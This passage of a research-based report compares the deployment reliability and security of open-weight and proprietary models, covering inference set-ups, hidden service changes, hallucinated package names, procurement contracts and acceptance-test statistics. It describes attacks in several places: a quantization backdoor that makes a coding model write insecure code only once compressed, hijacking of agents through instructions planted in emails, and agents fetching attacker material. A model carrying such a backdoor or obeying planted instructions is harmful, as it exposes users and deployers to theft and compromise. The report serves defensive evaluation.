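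*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports that quantized coding models generally withstood more kinds of noise than the originals, so quantization does not weaken a model in every respect. Security can also vary when precision stays the same. In a comparison by Pape and colleagues, changing only the server software shifted the share of harmful requests that got past the distilled DeepSeek model's safeguards by 8.9 percentage points.

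An attacker can exploit quantization by publishing a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone compresses it. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) gives results for a tampered version of StarCoder-1B, a small coding model. The share of its code that was secure fell from 49% at full precision to 2.7% at 8 bits, while its score on ordinary programming tasks rose slightly, from 11.1% to 13.7%. A similar attack aimed at a 4-bit format cut the share of secure code from 76.8% to 3.4%.

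The experiment used a very small, weak model, and the attack works only if the deployer downloads a tampered file. But a deployer who tested the full-precision version and then ran the compressed one would not detect the tampering. Deployers therefore have reason to get weights from the original developer, verify the file, and run security tests at the precision the product will use.

### How CAISI tests open models

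For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using a service hosted by the developer, Z.ai, or another provider. It used the settings Z.ai recommends, but warns that tests on hosted services could give different results, especially for security.

The agency ran an 8-bit version of the model because that seems to be what Z.ai serves to its own users. It also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks to rule out errors in its set-up, because small details can change the results. On the mathematics benchmarks, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai supplies lowered scores by 5–10%.

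A deployer that hosts its own model can check that its set-up is sound by reproducing the developer's scores. A deployer that buys access from a host also needs to test the model as served, because CAISI tested a carefully configured copy that the host's version may not match.

### Proprietary models can change unseen

A customer of a proprietary model usually avoids the template and parser faults that affected Kimi K2 on vLLM, because the developer builds the service around the model. But the customer has to detect changes without being able to see inside the service.

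Faults in a developer's own service can last for weeks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites Anthropic's disclosure of a bug that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens. Users got Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code. The weights had not changed, so pinning a model version did not protect customers.

Model names can also hide changes. An alias is a name that the vendor can point to a new version at any time, so a deployer that uses one may switch models without changing its own code. This happened with DeepSeek's service during Churilov's package test, and proprietary vendors can do the same. A specific name may not identify the model reliably either. Parikh found that Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 answered more like a later release, though a fixed hidden prompt could also explain this. Some services,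 including Claude Fable 5's, also pass some of their requests to another model.

Vendors, or the services that resell their models, may also add text to the customer's prompt. On OpenRouter, "What is today's date?" counts as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Parikh could not read the extra text or tell whether OpenRouter or the model's developer, xAI, had added it. GPT-5.5 gave the correct date although its billed token count included no added text, so token counts show only some of what a service adds.

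The best tests for such changes need a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues compare a host's tokens with those that the verifier's own copy would choose under the same random seed. The method allows for harmless numerical differences and can detect 4-bit quantization within about 300 tokens, but nobody outside the company that owns a proprietary model can run it on that model. Gao and colleagues compare endpoints with the developer's service, so their test has no reference for a closed model that only its developer serves. A customer can at least check a reseller against the developer's service. With the official service as the reference, Wang and colleagues' method distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models.

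The remaining check is to watch for change over time, which does not require the weights. When Parikh questioned 14 models again up to three months later, each model's most common answers were the same 89% of the time, so a sharp drop in that rate would be a warning that something had changed. It would not show whether the code had become less secure, so the deployer also needs to repeat its own security tests.

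When the vendor retires a pinned version, the deployer needs to run those tests on the successor too.

### Old and small versions that stay in use

Open-weight models have the opposite problem, because no one can force users to upgrade. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) analysed requests made in the last three months of 2025 through AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares hosts and routes requests between them. Among 16 groups of open models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together received 32% of requests, ahead of the newer V3.2 with about 25%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also remained heavily used after its successors came out.

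The data come from one service, are now a year old, and don't cover copies on private machines. Li and colleagues suggest that businesses stay with a version that has passed their own tests. This is sensible for stability, but it also leaves known weaknesses in place. For example, a version of R1 was far easier to hijack than leading US models in CAISI's 2025 tests.

Old proprietary models can also stay in use, but only as long as the vendor keeps serving them. In 2026, Parikh could still test GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, alongside ageing open models such as Mixtral 8x22B.

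Small models on personal computers are harder to track. Tang and Zheng note that Ollama's standard downloads of the small Qwen, Llama, Phi and Gemma models they tested are 4-bit versions. People who accept the default therefore get the compression level at which Haque and colleagues saw the largest rise in invented package names. The software around the model may also be out of date. Of 200 inference engines that Pape and colleagues surveyed in January 2026, 44 had gone six months without an update. All but one of those 44 were for people who host models themselves.

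### An acceptance procedure

A deployer can use the same procedure for open and proprietary models, with fewer checks available for the latter.

1. **Pin the set-up.** Name an exact model version, not an alias. For an open model, record the file's cryptographic hash, the precision, the chat template, the server software and its version, and the sampling and reasoning settings. For a hosted model, record the provider, the date, every setting in the request and any system identifier that the service returns. With a router such as OpenRouter, fix the host and switch off automatic fallbacks.
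2. **Reproduce a known result.** Run one or two benchmarks with published scores, using the developer's recommended settings and prompts. For a third-party host, also send the same requests to the developer's service, if it has one. Run the reference twice, because its disagreement with itself shows how much variation to expect. Investigate any larger difference before going on.
3. **Test the endpoint.** Use the product's real instructions, tools and filters, at the precision customers will get. Include the deployer's own tests for insecure code, invented packages, hijacking and false answers, and try to provoke calls to tools that the request does not offer. Count rejected requests and timeouts separately from the model's mistakes. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* sorts failures into those of the parser, the model and the endpoint, which also shows who has to fix them.
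4. **Repeat after each change.** Rerun the tests when the model, host, precision, server software, template or product instructions change. Hidden changes come without notice, so run a short set of fixed prompts on a schedule too, and the full tests whenever its results shift. The short set will catch only large changes.

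## Estimating security risk from error rates

To get from an error rate to an estimate of harm, a deployer can multiply five factors:

expected harm = number of uses × error rate × share that passes checks × share exploited × cost per case

Suppose programmers at the imaginary online shop accept 10,000 generated functions a year. Of these, 5% have a security hole, and a fifth of those get past the shop's tests. Attackers exploit 1% of the holes that reach the website, and each break-in costs $50,000. The expected loss is 10,000 × 5% × 20% × 1% × $50,000 = $50,000 a year. A model that writes insecure code 4% of the time would lower the expected loss to $40,000.

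The $10,000 saving is less certain than it looks, because the evidence for some factors is much better than for others.

| Factor | Where a number can come from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | The deployer's own logs | Measured |
| Error rate | Tests on the endpoint the deployer will use | Measured, for tasks like those in the test |
| Share that passes checks | Planting known flaws and counting how many get through | Measurable, but often a guess |
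| Share exploited | Records of attacks | Mostly a guess |
| Cost per case | Past incidents, legal and recovery costs | Mostly a guess |

If attackers exploit 0.1% of the vulnerabilities, the better model saves $1,000 a year. If they exploit 10%, it saves $100,000. The harm falls by a fifth in both cases because the guessed factors are the same for both models and cancel out of the ratio. A deployer can therefore rank two models without knowing how often attackers strike, but needs that rate to decide how much extra to pay for the better one.

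### A million package references

Package names are a good test of the formula because their error rates are well measured. According to Churilov, 4.80% of the packages named by the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 did not exist, compared with 4.09% for the proprietary Claude Sonnet 4.6. At those rates, a million package references from each model would include 48,000 invented names for DeepSeek and 40,900 for Claude, a difference of 7,100.

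If DeepSeek's user has a registry check that stops 95% of invented names, 2,400 get through, compared with 40,900 for a Claude user with no check. A check that stopped 15% would be enough to cancel out the difference between the models. If both users have the 95% check, the difference shrinks from 7,100 names to 355.

The error rate and the number of uses must be counted in the same unit, such as answers or package references. Per answer, DeepSeek's error rate is 2.66% and Claude's is 2.75%, a difference that could be due to chance. A deployer that counts answers instead of package references would therefore find no clear gap between the two models.

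The assumed 95% also doesn't distinguish harmless names from dangerous ones. The simplest registry check tests only whether a package exists, so it blocks unregistered names, which would only cause a failed installation, and passes every name that an attacker has registered. It also passes real packages that are not what the programmer wanted. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four package names that researchers had cited as invented by models and found that all four existed on PyPI. One of them, tabula, formats text tables and was last released in 2012, whereas a programmer who wanted to extract tables from PDF files needed tabula-py.

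Multiplying the average share that passes checks by the average share exploited gives the wrong answer, because the two are not independent. Starting from the names that can do harm is safer. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, one later carried confirmed malware, and 22 others became packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect. If models produce all the names equally often, a million references from DeepSeek would include about 21 to the confirmed malware, and a million from Claude would include about 18. If the 22 uninspected packages were all malicious too, the figures would be about 484 and 412.

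The models differ by an estimated 3 to 72 dangerous references per million. An existence check would remove none of these references, but a check against a list of packages that the deployer's staff have vetted would remove nearly all of them for either model.

### When the choice of model matters more

A safeguard on the worse model cancels out its disadvantage if it stops at least this share of errors:

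1 − (better model's error rate ÷ worse model's error rate)

The share is about 15% for the package names and much higher where the models differ more. An agent with broad permissions may have no safeguard at all.

Suppose the shop lets its customer-service agent issue refunds and change delivery addresses without review. Over a year, 10,000 of the emails it reads contain planted instructions. In the 2026 hijacking competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8% against the open-weight Kimi K2. At those rates, the shop would have 50 hijackings a year with Claude and 480 with Kimi.

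Close to 100% of these hijackings would be exploited, because the attacker is already active and nothing checks the agent's decision before the refund is issued. The shop would need a safeguard that stops about 90% of hijackings to make Kimi K2 as safe as Claude Opus 4.5. Competition rates do not predict real-world rates, but the difference between the models is large enough to matter even if the competition rates are several times too high. The proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, would have led to 850 hijackings, so choosing a proprietary model would not have been enough.

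Permissions can matter as much for coding agents. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents with command-line access can invent the name of a code repository or add-on, then fetch and act on an attacker's material. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the risks of letting agents write software, identifies the main risk as agents' growing authority and the limited oversight of their actions. According to the survey, most existing defences are still designed for assistants that only make suggestions.

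### AI-written flaws in real software

Field studies could replace some of the guesses in the formula. The most direct evidence comes from Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker that traces disclosed vulnerabilities to the changes that introduced them. By 24 March 2026, it had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI coding tools, including 43 of high or critical severity.

Vibe Security Radar had scanned 46,831 security advisories, but only 24% had a published fix that it could trace, so the 78 linked to AI-written code are about 0.7% of the traceable ones. This is surely an undercount, because the tracker identifies AI-written code by the signatures that coding tools leave in a project's history, such as a co-author line. According to its method page, it can't detect tools that leave no signature, and it doesn't cover closed-source code.

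Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 disclosed vulnerabilities linked to AI-generated code in seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, 35 of them in March. The rise could come from more use of AI, more visible signatures of that use, or worse code, and the count isn't enough to tell which. Because it covers disclosed vulnerabilities rather than break-ins, it also can't be used to estimate what share are exploited.

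#### Comparisons with human programmers

Not every field study finds AI-written code clearly worse than human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined changes that five commercial coding agents and human programmers proposed to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. A pattern search found a possible security problem in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the humans'. For example, the agents were less likely to write passwords directly into the code.

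The differences between products were larger. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the accepted changes from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent, compared with 11.5% for humans. Claude Code had the highest rate of possible security problems, at 9.5%, but its typical change was 495 lines long, against 52 for a human, which gave it more room for mistakes. Users also choose which agent gets which job, so the figures partly reflect the type of work as well as the quality of the code.

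*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) provides similar evidence. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous change to that file came from an agent less often than the agent's share of all changes would predict. The ratio of actual to predicted frequency ranged from 0.33 for Claude Code to 0.56 for Aider. However, the previous change to a file is not always the one that caused the bug.

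*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found more flaws in AI-written code and also shows where they came from. A scanner counted new security findings per 1,000 lines:

| How the code came about | New findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| People wrote it alone | 0.12 |
| People and an agent worked on it together | 0.15 |
| People accepted the agent's work without review | 0.47 |

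People may skip review on rushed or unimportant projects, which could explain part of the difference. The difference is still the best field evidence that the share of code passing checks depends on how people work with the agent. Code that people wrote with the agent was almost as clean as code they wrote alone.

Flaws in AI-written code can also persist. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) followed 302,600 AI-written changes in more than 6,000 projects. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of the changes introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the tracked problems were still in the latest version of the project. Style and maintainability problems made up 89.3% of the total, so security flaws may persist at a different rate.

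In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 live applications that people had built mainly by describing them to Claude Code or Lovable, an AI application builder. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per application. The audit covered only AI-built applications, so it cannot show whether human programmers would have done better.

#### Whether people notice the flaws

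Experiments have found conflicting effects of AI help on code security. In one, programmers with AI help wrote less secure code and trusted it more. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) contrasts this with another experiment, in which participants with AI help wrote more secure code. Both experiments date from the first years of coding assistants.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) concludes that if the person does not ask for security, users get whatever the model writes by default. A deployer can test its own reviewers by adding known flaws to code under review and counting how many they catch.

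### Attacks that used invented names

Attackers have used invented package names, or names that look invented, in several cases.

- **PhantomRaven:** This campaign on npm began in August 2025. Hackaday's *PhantomRaven Attack Exploits NPM’s Unchecked HTTP URL Dependency Feature* (2025) reports that it took advantage of names that language models make up. The registry removed some of the packages, but 80 later ones escaped detection.
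- **unused-imports:** According to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks*, models suggest this name in place of a real package, eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and an attacker had registered it. It still drew about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had put it under a security hold. Xygeni sells security software, and automated systems account for some downloads of any package.
- **react-codeshift:** Someone published instructions for coding agents that named this nonexistent package, and copies spread to 237 code repositories. A security researcher registered the name in January 2026 before an attacker could. Aikido, another security company, reports that it kept getting a couple of downloads a day, apparently from agents following the instructions.
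- **The 788 packages:** In August 2026 an attacker published more than 700 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* tracked 788 in all. Its headline blames slopsquatting, but the text says only that the names appear to be either invented by AI or randomly generated.

These cases confirm that the attack happens, but download counts do not show how many machines ran malicious code or how much their owners lost. So the last two factors in the formula are still guesses.

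None of the field studies and attack reports can show whether open-weight or proprietary models cause more harm, because they don't identify the model. The studies of code record the coding tool, and one tool can run several models. Cursor's signature could mark code from Composer 2, which Cursor built on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. The attack reports leave out which model invented the names. A deployer can trace later flaws in its own products to their source by recording the model, version and host with every change.

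### Errors that many models share

Having a second model check the first can reduce risk. If two models each fail on 5% of tasks and their errors are independent, both fail on 5% × 5% = 0.25% of tasks, so the second model removes 95% of the first model's errors.

Tasks that are hard for one model are often hard for another. If two models each have an error rate e and the correlation between their errors is φ, both fail on a fraction e² + φ × e × (1 − e) of tasks.

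| Correlation between the models' errors | Both models fail | Errors removed by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, about ten times as many errors get through as the two error rates suggest.

Research on exam questions shows that models often make the same errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave 37 models more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all 37 failed the same 160. If each model had independently got half the questions wrong, the chance of all 37 failing a given question would be about 1 in 137 billion. On one question, all the models chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

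Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, using one to check another may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

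Kim and colleagues also found that models judging other models' answers overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A strong model reviewing a weaker model's code could likewise miss flaws that it would have introduced itself. The studies used exam questions, though, and the models' errors may be more or less correlated for security flaws. Deployers can estimate this correlation by running both models on the same security tests and counting the tasks that both fail.

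#### What shared errors mean for switching models

Replacing a model with a better one lowers the number of errors, however correlated the errors are, but the harm may fall less because shared errors are the most useful to attackers. Georgia Tech's Hanqing Zhao points out that someone who finds a faulty pattern in one AI-written project can scan thousands of others for it. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which traced AI-written code through the top 1,000 GitHub projects, found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects.

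All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. These were under 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all the times a model named a nonexistent package. If attackers registered only those 104 names, and two models produced them equally often, switching from one model to the other would not reduce the risk, even if it eliminated thousands of other invented names. Switching models also currently does little about log injection, which nearly all the tested families get wrong.

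### Safeguards and the factors they reduce

Some safeguards prevent errors, some catch them, and some limit the damage.

| Safeguard | Factor it reduces | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the model to approved package names as it writes | Error rate | Liu, Liu and colleagues cut invented names to zero on five small models |
| Asking for secure code | Error rate | Large gains in some tests and almost none in others |
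| Scanning code for known patterns | Share that passes checks | In A.S.E 2.0, scanning missed 40% of the programs that attacks broke |
| Review by the same model | Share that passes checks | In the test by Blain and Noiseux, models caught 70 of 89 of their own flaws |
| Human review | Share that passes checks | In *SWE-chat*, joint work had a third as many findings as unreviewed AI code |
| Blocking packages' installation scripts | Share exploited | Would not have stopped the 788 npm packages, which attack when a program loads them |
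| Limiting an agent's permissions | Cost per case | Works without anyone spotting the error |

Scanning is cheap enough to run on all code, but how well it works depends on the kind of flaw. GitHub's CodeQL found none of the 90 flaws that Blain and Noiseux had confirmed with a solver, most of which were in C programs. Scanning may work much better for a deployer whose code is mainly web pages.

Combining checks helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests, because different checks tend to miss the same flaws. If a scanner misses 40% of flaws and a reviewer misses 30%, then 12% get past both when the misses are independent. If the scanner only catches flaws that the reviewer would catch anyway, 30% get through. The most useful second check looks for different things. For example, a scanner is good at finding a dangerous command, while a person is better at noticing that a page shows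 private data to the wrong user.

Tests that attack the finished program come closest to measuring security risk, but someone has to write them. *AI Code in the Wild* found that when review is shallow, AI-introduced flaws last longer and spread to more files and projects. Human review therefore reduces both the number of flaws and the time attackers have to find them.

Permission limits are the only safeguard in the table that does not depend on predicting or detecting the mistake, so they also work on errors that every model shares. If the shop's agent can only draft refunds for an employee to approve, most of the 480 hijackings in the example produce only unusual drafts. Reviewing the drafts takes staff time, and an employee who approves everything without reading it provides no protection. Similarly, a coding agent can run on a separate machine without passwords or access to customer data,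 where installing a malicious package exposes much less.

### Cheaper models and greater use

People use cheaper models more, which can widen the gap in errors. Suppose DeepSeek's lower price leads a company to generate 50% more code than it would have with Claude, increasing its package references from 1 million to 1.5 million. The number of invented names then rises from 48,000 to 72,000. That is 31,100 more than Claude's 40,900, a gap more than four times the 7,100 that comes from the error rates alone.

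Whether the extra names add risk depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If people would have written the extra code, they would have made mistakes too, and Kraishan's results suggest the number of security flaws might have been similar. If nobody would have written it, all of its flaws add to the company's total.

AI's share of new code has grown rapidly. Google and Microsoft said in 2025 that AI wrote more than 20% of their new code (Liu, Widyasari et al.). By July 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) put AI's share of all code at half. When the error rate stays flat, as it has in Veracode's tests, the number of flaws grows with use.

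Greater use can also weaken code review. Kraishan argues that reviewers' attention is becoming the bottleneck, with changes from GitHub Copilot already receiving 3.6 human reviews each on average. Suppose a team can properly review 100 changes a month, 5% of changes contain a flaw, and review stops 80% of flaws. If the team makes 100 changes, one flaw gets through. If a cheaper model leads the team to make 300 changes, one flaw still gets through in the 100 it reviews, and ten get through in the 200 it doesn't. Eleven times as many flaws get through, even though the error rate is the same.

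A model with a 4% error rate would only reduce those eleven flaws to about nine. The team would gain more by using part of the money it saves to pay for more reviewers, or by generating no more code than it can read.

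## Reliability requirements in procurement

A deployer that buys a model, or a product built on one, can pass part of the risk back to its supplier by writing reliability requirements into the contract. US government agencies have started to do this. EU law sets requirements for some products regardless of the contract's terms.

### What US agencies ask of their suppliers

Federal agencies follow the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, except those for the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

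Agencies must test the products that bidders offer as far as practicable. Their contracts must let them keep evaluating a system after they buy it, and vendors must give them the access and time to do so. Agencies must choose the data for their own evaluations. That data should resemble the real work as closely as possible, and the vendor should not be able to see it, which helps prevent contamination.

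In the memorandum, OMB only encourages agencies to make vendors meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one fails. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, is stricter about high-impact AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. According to the National Law Review, agencies must pause or stop any such use that does not meet that memorandum's minimum requirements.

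The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the government, has added a clause on language models (552.239-7001) to its contracts, in effect since 19 October 2026. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run automated tests for truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor pays decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order's value.

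The most useful terms for other buyers cover testing and replacement, and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy them. The government can benchmark the system as its own staff will use it, not a separate demonstration copy. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the successor alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 days if it is a minor one.

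Under these terms, a contractor has seven days to report a change that makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards, but that period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the customer may already have been using the worse model for weeks. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor. A buyer therefore needs to know who controls the retirement date. In Zava's example, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown of its own evaluation service for the same day, so a customer relying on that service could have lost its testing tools when it needed them.

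NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI* (2024), also known as SP 800-218A, adds AI-specific practices to the agency's general framework for writing secure software. It offers advice to companies that train models, companies that build on them and organisations that buy the results. A buyer can ask a supplier to follow this advice, but it covers how to develop a model and sets no limit on how often the model may be wrong.

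The memorandum and the GSA clause largely leave out AI that a contractor uses internally. OMB excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, though it tells agencies to consider requiring disclosure. The GSA clause normally does not apply to tools that the government neither receives nor uses. If a contractor's programmers generate a website with a language model and deliver only the website, neither text's testing rules apply, and any security holes in the code reach the agency.

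### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it for as long as they are in use. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must state in the instructions the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour, for example through manipulated inputs.

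These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as toys. Most of the uses in the preceding sections, including coding assistants, are not high-risk at all. (The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models concern releases rather than purchases.)

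The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Their other duties start on 11 December 2027. They must take due care that components from other suppliers do not weaken the product's security, and the Act explicitly includes open-source components that nobody sells. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and fix it in its own product.

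It is unclear how this applies to a language model. The Act defines a component as hardware or software, and software as computer code, so a lawyer could argue that a file of weights is neither. But the product around the weights is certainly software, and it must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Since participants in the 2026 hijacking competition hijacked all 13 models, a manufacturer can hardly promise that its agent is immune. A more realistic way to comply is to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

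The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, property damage or the loss of private data from such a product can claim from the manufacturer without having to prove negligence. If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, courts must presume that it is defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. A manufacturer that breaks the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore be easier to sue.

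The directive does not cover many of the harms that unreliable models cause. Companies cannot claim under it, and people cannot claim for financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. In the earlier example, the customers whose records the intruder copied from the shop would have to rely on data protection law instead.

### Who answers for a free model inside a product

Suppose a company sells a photo-storage app with an AI agent that sorts pictures. An attacker hides instructions in a shared image, the agent follows them, and a family loses its photographs. Under the directive, the company may have to compensate the family whichever model it used. Whether anyone else shares the cost of compensation depends on how the company got the model.

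| Model inside the app | Can the family also claim from the model's developer? | Can the app's seller recover money from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Free and open-source, released outside any commercial activity | No | Probably not |
| Free to download, from a company that earns money from the model | Unclear | Depends on the licence |
| Proprietary, bought as a service | Possibly, if the model is defective | Depends on the contract |

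The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software, including an AI model, into a commercial product is still liable for it.

Few of the leading open-weight models come from volunteers. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights but also sells access to the model, so a court could well find that the release was commercial. Many open-weight licences also restrict use in ways that free and open-source licences do not, so those models might not qualify for the exemption. No court has ruled on either point, because the directive does not apply yet. Until a court does, a careful seller should assume that it alone will pay any compensation, and budget for that when comparing a free model with a paid one.

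US buyers usually have to set reliability requirements by contract. Under the GSA clause, the contractor that sells to the government remains responsible for complying with the clause when it uses subcontractors. A developer that only posted its weights online has signed no contract, so neither the government nor the contractor can sue it for breach.

### What the rules leave out

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for a particular task, measured on the model as the customer will receive it.

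| Rule | Limit on errors | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Agencies may set one | By the agency, on its own data |
| GSA clause | "Reasonable efforts", with no reported figure | By the government, if it wishes |
| SP 800-218A | None | By developers, following general advice |
| AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate" level that the provider declares | Mainly by the provider |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No known exploitable vulnerabilities | By the manufacturer |
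| Product Liability Directive | The safety that people are entitled to expect | By a court, after the harm |

Lawmakers have good reasons to avoid setting a maximum failure rate. One percent would be far too strict for a tool that suggests holiday gifts and too lax for one that approves prescriptions, and any number in a statute would soon be out of date. But a buyer knows its own task, so it can set a number in the contract.

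### Drafting the missing requirement

Suppose the imaginary online shop is buying an agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. Its requirement could have seven parts.

1. Task: The agent handles refund requests by email. It fails if it refunds an order against the shop's written rules, changes an address without an identity check, or shows one customer's data to another.
2. Test set: The shop writes the tasks from its own past emails and keeps them from the supplier. They include ordinary requests, requests that the agent should turn down and emails with planted instructions, in stated proportions.
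3. Rate: Fewer than 1% of tasks may end in a failure. The agent must also complete at least 90% of the legitimate requests.
4. Confidence bound: The upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval must be below 1%, not just the measured rate.
5. Served configuration: The test runs on the endpoint that customers will use, with the same model version, precision, instructions, tools and filters. The supplier records all of these.
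6. Retest trigger: The shop repeats the test when any recorded item changes, when the supplier reports a decline, when a short weekly check gives unusual results, and at least once a year.
7. Remedy: If the agent fails a retest, the supplier restores the last version that passed within two days. Until then, the agent only drafts refunds for an employee to approve. If the supplier cannot restore it, the shop stops paying and may leave without penalty.

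The 90% minimum prevents an agent from passing by refusing everything. The contract should also forbid the supplier from storing the test emails or training on them, since the test sends them to the supplier's servers. The shop still needs new tasks for each retest, because it cannot check whether the supplier complied.

The remedy depends on who holds the weights. A supplier that hosts an open-weight model can keep the old weights and restore them whenever the shop asks. If the agent runs on another company's proprietary model, the supplier can promise to restore an old version only while that company still offers it, so the supplier should name a substitute model in advance and put it through the same test.

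An organization that downloads weights and runs them itself has no supplier to sign the clause. It can still use the first six parts as its own launch conditions, but its only remedies are those it prepares.

### The acceptance test

If an agent fails a share p of tasks and the tasks are independent, it gets through n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the shop needs enough tasks that an agent with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

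0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The agent must therefore complete 299 tasks without a failure. For small rates, a quick estimate is 3 divided by the target rate, which gives 300 here. A target of 0.1% would take 2,995 tasks.

This is the smallest test that can show an agent meets the requirement, but it rejects many good agents. An agent that fails only 0.5% of the time would complete all 299 tasks without a failure in just 22% of tests. The shop can reject fewer good agents by running a longer test and allowing a few failures.

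| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% | just under 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% | just under 5% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.9% | 57% | just under 5% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99.9% | 77% | just under 5% |

All four tests protect the shop equally well from an agent that fails 1% of the time. The longer ones mainly protect the supplier, so the supplier could reasonably choose the length and pay for the extra tasks. The shop must fix the length before testing starts. If it stops as soon as the results look good, or lets a failed supplier try again, the 95% confidence no longer holds. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three attempts.

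The calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of the shop's real work, so rewordings of the same email provide much less evidence than different emails.

It also does not describe a determined attacker, who searches for an email that works and sends it repeatedly instead of sending a random sample. Attacks tailored to one model succeed far more often than standard ones, as the tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed. To test for planted instructions, the shop should therefore also hire skilled testers, give them a fixed number of hours and attempts, and state in the contract which actions they must never be able to trigger.

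A 1% limit can be too loose. If 10,000 of the emails in a year contained planted instructions, it would still allow 100 hijackings. Yet on many tasks, no model would meet the limit on its own. No model in Churilov's test for invented package names would have met it, nor would any of the new flagships that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested for insecure code. With an approved list of packages, however, five small open models invented no names. The limit should therefore apply to the whole product, including its filters and permission controls, which gives suppliers a reason to add these safeguards.

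### Whether to hold open and proprietary models to one limit

The best argument for a single limit for open-weight and proprietary models is that a customer whose refund goes to a thief loses the same amount whichever kind of model made the mistake. A single limit also means the buyer doesn't have to judge reliability by whether a model is open-weight or proprietary, which is a poor predictor. In figures Schneier reproduced for proprietary models, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna.

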